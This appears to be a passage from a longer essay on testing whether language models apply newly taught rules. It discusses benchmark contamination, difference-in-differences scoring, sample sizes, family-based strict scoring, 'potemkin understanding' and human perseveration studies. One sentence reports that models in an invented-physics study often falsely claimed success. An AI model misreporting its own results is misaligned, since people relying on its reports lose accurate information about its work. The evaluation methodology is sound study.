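Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second, however different the wording. They searched the published training data of the open model Olmo 3, covering all the data from the later stages of training but only 1 percent of the much larger body of text used at the start. Even so, they found semantic duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76 percent of the harder problems in CodeForces.

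The usual filters look for shared wording, and none removed more than 6.5 percent of these duplicates. In a matched family, for example, a wording filter would flag Ana's question as a copy of Ben's, although the answers differ, and could easily miss a rewording of Ben's question that has the same answer.

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points both on that half and on the half the model had not seen. Training on texts that were only similar to the questions made little difference. When the researchers mixed in duplicates at roughly the rate they had found in Olmo's data, accuracy on unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points.

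Accuracy on a different test of reasoning about stories stayed flat, so the researchers describe the gain as shallow generalisation. This comparison is weak because Olmo scored close to chance on that test before and after training, so a small improvement in reasoning might not have shown up. But the gain on unseen questions is enough to cause problems for a lesson test. If all the families follow the template "half price below a certain age", a model that practises on some of them may improve on the rest without learning to use a new rule from a lesson. Some families should therefore use rules with a different structure, such as a weekend surcharge or a fee that depends on two conditions.

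### Scoring the gap

Suppose a model takes the review and trap questions before and after study, with these results:

| | Review | Trap | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before study | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| After study | 88% | 49% | 39 points |
| Change | +18 | −6 | +24 |

The final gap is 39 points, but 15 of those existed before the lesson, perhaps because the trap questions were harder. Only 24 points came with study:

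(88 − 70) − (49 − 55) = 18 + 6 = 24.

This calculation is called a difference in differences. Of the 24 points, 18 come from the improvement on review questions, so the result does not mean that studying did 24 points of harm. If trap accuracy had also risen by 18 points, the gap would have stayed at 15.

The 6-point fall on trap questions can also combine two opposite effects. Suppose a copy of the model that studied without the misleading practice items gets 66 percent of the traps right. Then the lessons raised trap accuracy by 11 points, from 55 to 66, and the misleading practice items lowered it by 17, to 49. A model with these scores has learned something it can use, but misleading examples often stop it from using it.

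A model could plausibly score 70 percent before study on a subject it partly knows, such as English grammar. On open-ended questions about an invented permit, it should score close to zero on every type. The gap between types before study will then also be close to zero, whether or not the traps are harder, so it can't be used to correct for difficulty. That correction has to come from the version without Ben's item and the freshly worded question.

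### How often does the old answer come back?

Accuracy alone does not show whether a model is reusing answers. For that, the tester needs to count reused-answer errors. If the test above had 200 trap questions, the full results might be:

| Answer to the trap question | No study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 110 | 98 |
| Wrong, matches the earlier answer | 12 | 58 |
| Wrong in some other way | 78 | 44 |

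The reused-answer rate is the number of matching errors divided by the number of trap questions. It rises from 6 percent (12 of 200) to 29 percent (58 of 200). The 6 percent is the rate when the model has never seen the earlier question, and those matches come from coincidence or a common mistake.

Accuracy dropped only slightly, but the mix of errors changed much more. The model made 46 more reused-answer errors and 34 fewer errors of other kinds, so the total rose by only 12. As a share of all errors, reused-answer errors rose from 13 to 57 percent, but partly because other errors became less common. Dividing by the number of questions instead keeps the two changes separate.

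With invented content, a model that has not studied will almost never answer 40, so nearly every 40 after study would count as an increase. Comparing against the version that leaves out Ben's item is more useful, because a model that overlooks the discount will answer 40 with or without that item. Only the extra 40s that appear when the item is included can be due to it.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, measured something similar for material from training. They took school maths problems that a model had solved without written reasoning at least once in ten attempts, changed one number in each, and counted how often the model still gave the original answer. Three models with 7 to 32 billion weights did this on 27 to 32 percent of the English problems without written reasoning, and on 16 to 25 percent when they could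 reason in writing first.

These rates are upper limits on reuse. About 10 percent of the edits did not change the answer, and with up to ten attempts per problem, some matches may be accidental. The test also lacked a condition in which the model had never seen the original, which would have shown how many matches to expect by chance.

The same study included paraphrases with unchanged answers. Without written reasoning, the models solved 70 to 86 percent of these in English, again within ten attempts. The baseline for the original wording was 100 percent because the researchers had picked problems that the model had solved at least once, sometimes perhaps by luck. A second run of the original wording would probably also have scored below 100 percent, so a test should include one.

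### How many families are enough?

The scores above are only as reliable as the number of questions behind them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing scores question by question when two models answer the same set, and the same method works for one model before and after study. Suppose that of the 200 trap questions, 30 went from right to wrong and 18 went from wrong to right. The net loss is 12 questions, or 6 points, and the margin of error depends mainly on the 48 that changed:

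1.96 × √(48 − 12²/200) / 200 ≈ 6.7 points.

The true change could therefore range from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 1. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would widen the margin to about 10 points.

To plan a test, it helps to turn the calculation round. For each family, let d be the gain on the review question minus the gain on the trap question. If d has variance σ² from one family to the next, the number of families needed to detect an average difference of δ is roughly

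n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ².

The 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. If the four scores in each family were independent, σ² would be the sum of p(1 − p) over the four accuracies:

0.21 + 0.11 + 0.25 + 0.25 ≈ 0.81.

Detecting the 24-point change in the gap would then take about 110 families. A change half as large would take about 440, because n is proportional to 1/δ². Detecting the 6-point fall on trap questions would take about 540 trap questions, even with a correlation of 0.5 between a question's scores before and after study. A test with 200 families can therefore show that the gap grew but leave it unclear whether trap accuracy fell.

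These numbers apply only if the families are independent. If 110 families come from ten lessons, a single confusing lesson can affect eleven of them. Miller recommends calculating clustered standard errors, which allow for related questions. On one reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Adding new lessons therefore makes the estimate more precise than adding the same number of questions about existing lessons.

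Asking each question several times also reduces the variance of the score, but only up to a point. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly across the questions, asking each question twice reduces the variance by a third and asking four times halves it, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against making a model's answers less random just to get steadier scores, since this can change the behaviour being tested.

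*evalci* (2026), a software library, can calculate the sample size needed to compare two sets of scores, including when the same questions tend to be hard in both. It also corrects for multiple comparisons, which matters with six types of question and five conditions because a few differences will look significant by chance.

### Requiring every answer to be right

Average accuracy can also hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test made of 136 families of four questions that most people can answer, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a simple rule for rearranging letters. Each family has one original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the same logic and difficulty, though the correct answer sometimes changes. Eighteen models answered every question six times.

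The strictest score estimates how often a model would get all four questions right on four attempts each, which makes 16 correct answers in a row. If a model answers a question correctly in c of its six runs, the chance that four runs drawn from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs out of c. This gives 1 for six correct runs, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. The family's score is the product of the four results, so a single slip in 24 runs cuts it from 100 to 33 percent, while ordinary accuracy is still 96 percent.

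The top five models scored 96 to 98 percent on single tries but averaged 86 percent on this measure. As with CL-bench's strict marking, much of the drop follows from arithmetic. A model with an independent 97 percent chance of answering correctly on each run would get 16 in a row only about 61 percent of the time. The five models did better than that because their errors were concentrated on a few questions, some of which they got wrong every time.

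The drop is not evidence that these models learn superficially, because the exam doesn't teach them anything before testing them. The variants are also not traps. Models failed the original question most often in about a quarter of the families with failures, as expected if all four questions were equally hard. About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. Only 8 percent came from solving the familiar version of a puzzle or accepting a false premise, the errors most similar to reusing an old answer.

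The exam is more useful here as an example of how to build families of related questions. After people had tried the original questions, Kelly and colleagues checked 251 families and discarded 115 because of ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys, variants that changed the task, or problems with the automatic grading. Some odd variants may still get through. In one family that passed, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant had 78 failed runs, while the other three questions had 11 in total. Anyone using a permit test with only one trap per rule could easily mistake a quirk of that question for a failure to transfer the rule.

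The results also show why reasoning effort must stay the same in every condition. Reducing it from high to low lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's family score on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 97.5 to 55.1 percent. That drop is larger than most of the effects a lesson test would be designed to detect.

Scoring by family also helps with trap questions. A model that charges everyone 40 marks gets Ben's question right and Ana's wrong, so it averages 50 percent on the two, the same as a model that applies the discount correctly half the time. If the family counts only when both answers are right, the first model scores zero.

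## Does a failed trap question show a lack of understanding?

A model may state the permit rule correctly, including the half price for residents under 20, and then charge 19-year-old Ana the full 40 marks. This mistake alone doesn't show that the model knows the words of the rule without understanding it, because people often know a rule and still slip when applying it. That conclusion would also require assuming that Ana's question has one clear answer and is no harder than the review question in other ways, and that the model was trying to do what the tester wanted.

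Some of the disagreement is about the word "understand". If understanding a rule means applying it reliably in any wording, which is roughly what scoring by family measures, the wrong answer counts against the model whatever caused it. If it means having the rule available to use, one wrong answer is much weaker evidence. This matters in practice because a model that lacks the rule needs to learn it, while a model that has it may only need a context without Ben's item.

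### Four explanations

Ana's 40 marks could have at least four causes, which predict different results when the tester changes the question or the context:

| Explanation | Same case in fresh wording | Trap with Ben's item removed | Trap with a note that Ben's item is only an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the rule | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| It learned the rule, but a familiar cue overrode it | Right | Right | Often still wrong |
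| The trap is harder or ambiguous | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| It took Ben's item as an instruction | Perhaps wrong | Right | Right |

These predictions are rough, and one model can fail different questions for different reasons. If difficulty causes the failures, people should also do badly on the trap. In MemTrapBench, models did much better on the same questions without the misleading memory, so difficulty can't explain most of those failures. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model lacks an ability. The fine-tuned models that failed Shi's two-step questions did much better once they had a usable bridge for the second step.

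*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) provides evidence for the first two explanations. Models had to work out an invented law and then calculate with it. Under this law, quantities in four very different domains all decay exponentially at the same rate. Three models had five trials each, and none passed every stage in any trial. In eight trials, the model had not learned the law because it failed to work it out, most often by not recognising that one rate applied everywhere.

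Claude passed this first stage in four of its five trials but failed a later stage in all four. In the typical calculation error, a model named the decay correctly but then used a formula from ordinary physics. This error would be expected if old training overrode a rule the model had just worked out. The evidence would be more convincing with a control problem for which no ordinary formula exists, since a model can name a law and still be bad at calculating with it. Asking the models whether they had succeeded would not have settled the matter, because their reports of success were often false.

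*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) altered standard definitions and asked models whether the altered versions were correct. All the models missed 69 of them. In some cases, a model noticed the problem in its written reasoning but accepted the definition anyway, which the paper attributes to the model's confidence in a familiar definition.

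One alteration only removed the words "in a primary element" from a definition of a standby component that takes over when a failure occurs. A sensible reader could accept the shorter version as incomplete but not wrong. Both reasoning models accepted it, while models without extended reasoning read it more literally and flagged the gap. This was one of 78 definitions on which the reasoning models did worse than at least one of the others, and a charitable reading may explain some of those results.

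To separate a familiar cue from a misread instruction, a tester can state the instruction outright. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes small agents that repeat a software command they have just seen fail. Forbidding the command made them slightly more likely to repeat it. When the software instead replaced the text of the failed command with a description of what went wrong, the log-probability of repeating it fell by 13.22, which corresponds to multiplying the probability by

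e^(−13.22) ≈ 1/550,000.

When the models always chose their most likely next token, none of them then repeated the exact command. More copies of the failed command in the context made repetition more likely. The wording itself was probably the cue, because the prohibition should have helped if the agents had taken the old command as an instruction. However, these were small models copying an exact string, which is a cruder mistake than applying Ben's price to Ana.

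*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) provides weaker evidence for the instruction explanation. Models had to perform a task that combined several simpler ones, and adding examples of the simple tasks lowered their accuracy. When the researchers presented the same kind of examples differently, most models benefited from them, though small ones still lost a little accuracy. The models may have misread what the simple examples were for, but the new format may also just have been easier to use.

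### Tests designed for people

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal argument about when a few right answers are evidence of understanding. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

Let X be the set of all text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that assigns 1 to everything in X that it treats as valid and 0 to everything else. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of all interpretations that people might have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of items for which

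if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A person who gets every item in S right must understand the concept. Short exams can work for people because, according to Mancoridis and colleagues, people misunderstand a concept in only a few predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

Suppose people misread the permit rule in only three ways: nobody gets the discount, everybody gets it, or the age limit is 18. Then Ben's and Ana's questions form a keystone set, because each misreading gives a wrong answer to at least one. But a model might halve the price for anyone whose name begins with A. It would answer both questions correctly and then charge 12-year-old Tom the full price. The paper uses the term "potemkin" for a case like Tom's, which a model gets wrong despite passing the keystone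 questions.

The paper concludes that keystone questions are valid for models if F_l, the set of interpretations that models might have, equals F_h, the set that people might have. This condition is stronger than necessary, because it would be enough if no wrong interpretation in F_l passed the keystone set S. But nobody can list everything in F_l, so testers can't assume that an exam for people works for models. In MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren’t people*, Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind makes a similar point about psychological tests, which rely on assumptions that may not hold for language models.

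The argument explains how a model can pass a review question without understanding the rule. It is less useful for interpreting a failed trap question, because it assumes each model has a single fixed interpretation of the rule. A model that interprets the rule correctly but makes a mistake on Ana's case therefore counts as having the wrong interpretation, just like a model that never learned about the discount.

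### Defining a concept and using it

To look for potemkins, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly:

| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
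| Write an example that meets set conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem rhyme, then chose "soft" to rhyme with "out". When asked, it said the two words do not rhyme. It also stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, but suggested 4 as the missing side of a triangle with sides 7 and 2.

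Critics have objected that the scoring exaggerates the problem. For the yes-or-no task, the researchers doubled the error rate:

potemkin rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy).

This correction reasonably puts random guessing at 1. The ordinary error rate is therefore half of 0.55, so the models got nearly three quarters of the questions right, though a reader could easily think they got more than half wrong. The other two rates are already ordinary error rates, and halving them too would understate the failures.

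A more serious objection is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. A correct definition is a keystone only if people who can define a concept can also use it, and students often memorise definitions that they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues answer the worry that their tasks were too hard with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. The rhyme and triangle examples are convincing, but a few chosen examples can't show how often people would fail the other tasks.

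The researchers also tried requiring up to four correct classifications as well as the definition, and found that this made later success only modestly more likely. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. A model with an independent 90 percent chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

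Some of the writing tasks tested more than the concept. A model might have to write a passage about friendship that uses a particular literary device, contains dialogue and includes the word "gravity". For symmetric games, where payoffs depend on the players' choices but not on who the players are, the prompt could require every number in the payoff table to be different, even across players. Taken literally, this is impossible, because players who make the same choice receive the same payoff. Gemini 2.0 failed all the game theory writing tasks for concepts it had defined correctly, but misclassified only about 18 percent of the examples in that subject. This large difference suggests that the extra conditions or the automatic grading caused some of the failures.

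Some of the grading looks doubtful. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding* reproduces items and graded answers from the benchmark. In one item, John and Alexa are choosing what to wear on a date, and the model must make their game symmetric. The only asymmetry is that John gets 2 and Alexa gets −3 if both dress up. Gemini 2.0 changed this to 2 each and left the other payoffs alone, which solves the problem, but its answer is marked "incorrect". GPT-4o changed it to 3 each, and its answer is marked "correct". Unless Gemini's answer went wrong later, this is a grading error.

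The paper's test of self-contradiction is less vulnerable to bad answer keys. A model writes an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, says whether it is one. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32 percent of the time, so either its writing or its judgement must often have been wrong. But the reasoning model o3-mini did so less than 2 percent of the time, even though the paper describes incoherence as present in every model. (These are again half the published scores.)

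The paper also reports an automated "lower bound" on potemkins, based on how often models misjudge answers they have written to their own questions. The overall rate was 0.62, or 31 percent before doubling. The researchers call it a lower bound because a model can overlook its own mistakes. But the test also asks the model to insert a subtle error into an answer. If the change leaves the answer correct and the model then accepts it, the procedure still counts a potemkin. The true rate of misunderstanding could therefore be below the reported bound. This may partly explain why o3-mini scored 0.66 on this measure but hardly ever contradicted itself on the other.

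### Water jars and habits in people

The assumption that anyone who understands a rule will apply it is clearly false for people. In Luchins's water-jar experiments, first published in 1942, adults who could certainly subtract 3 from 23 kept using a longer method that they had just practised. A later version of the task, described in *Mind the Trap*, includes problems of three kinds:

| Jars A, B, C | Goal | Practised method, B − A − 2C | Shorter method |
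|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 100: works | None |
| 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 20: works | A − C = 20 |
| 14, 39, 8 | 6 | 9: fails | A − C = 6 |

The last kind, called an extinction problem, is closest to Ana's question because the old method gives a wrong answer. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* summarises earlier findings that people who have practised the old method take longer to solve such problems or don't solve them. It would be odd to conclude that someone who fails one straight after practice doesn't understand subtraction.

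Haq and colleagues ran a similar test on language models, although the study is tiny. In one condition, models first received solved equations in which a repeated number cancels, a shortcut that fails on the equations they then had to solve. An effect like the one in people should have lowered accuracy, but accuracy rose in four of six comparisons and stayed the same in the other two. The cue was weak, though, because a model can detect that no number repeats in the new equations.

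People persist with an old method for different reasons, so there is no single human cause to assume when a model does the same. Eye-tracking studies suggest that people who never switch keep looking at the parts of a problem that the familiar solution uses. *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy* found that people on a different task could detect the alternative, but persisted because of how they understood the task and how willing they were to explore. This resembles a model taking earlier examples as an instruction.

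People and models can also behave differently and get the same score. People in the water-jar experiments reuse a procedure with new numbers, so they can't simply be copying an earlier answer. The small agents in *Feedback That Backfires* repeated an exact string of text and stopped when the software reworded it. A better test of whether the causes are alike would make the same change for people and models, such as rewording the practice problems or warning that the method may stop working, and compare their responses.

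### Familiar from training or familiar from the lesson

Psychologists also distinguish habits by their origin. *Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition* separates a long-term mental set, which comes from expertise, from a short-term one, which comes from repeating a solution over a short period. For a language model, the corresponding difference is between material from its original training and material it has just received. Ben's item involves material the model has just received, while many well-known examples of models failing easy questions involve material from the original training.

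*Recitation over Reasoning*, by Yan, Xu and colleagues, introduced RoR-Bench, a set of simple reasoning problems with subtly changed conditions. Changing one phrase could cut the performance of leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, by 60 percent on problems at primary-school level. The researchers suggest that the models were reciting solutions from their training data. Such a failure shows that an old solution can override the text of a question. It is weak evidence about whether the model could learn a new rule from a lesson, because the test didn't include one.

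In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used a problem without a trap. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters each of her brothers has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also their sister. Changing N and M leaves the problem equally hard, but GPT-4's accuracy was close to zero with one pair of numbers and close to 100 percent with another.

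As a control, the researchers asked how many girls there were in total. The answer is also M + 1, and models that scored near zero on the original question did well. They could evidently read the numbers, count Alice as a girl and add one. It is therefore hard to say that these models simply had or lacked the rule. The prompt contained no earlier example to copy, so the cause must lie in how training had prepared the models for particular versions of the question. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that they used only four to six sets of numbers per problem.

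Further training can hide this kind of weakness. After Nezhurina and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the problem, it went from almost no correct answers to nearly perfect scores on most versions, but it still did badly on a similar problem with both Alice and Bob. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the original problem became public, showed the same pattern without their fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the problem had leaked into its training data, but they could not check.

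Reasoning models did better, but unevenly. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59 percent. A smaller model trained on its reasoning scored 0.3 percent on that version, despite getting 94 percent on a standard test of much harder mathematics. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70 percent across three versions of the problem, and their scores varied only slightly when the numbers in the problem changed.

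All of these models are now old. Delays like this are common in academic research. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the median paper in its audit tested a model almost one generation behind the best available at the time of evaluation. The answers that Stanford AIMS Lab reproduces also come from the models in the original potemkin study, so they can't show whether newer models still fail.

Results on comparable questions suggest that the newest models mostly avoid the simplest failures. The best models in Humanity's First Exam answered nearly all of its easy questions correctly on a single try, and few of the errors came from solving the familiar version of a puzzle. But the invented physics problems of 2026 show that a model can still fall back on ordinary knowledge when it has to apply a new rule throughout a longer calculation.
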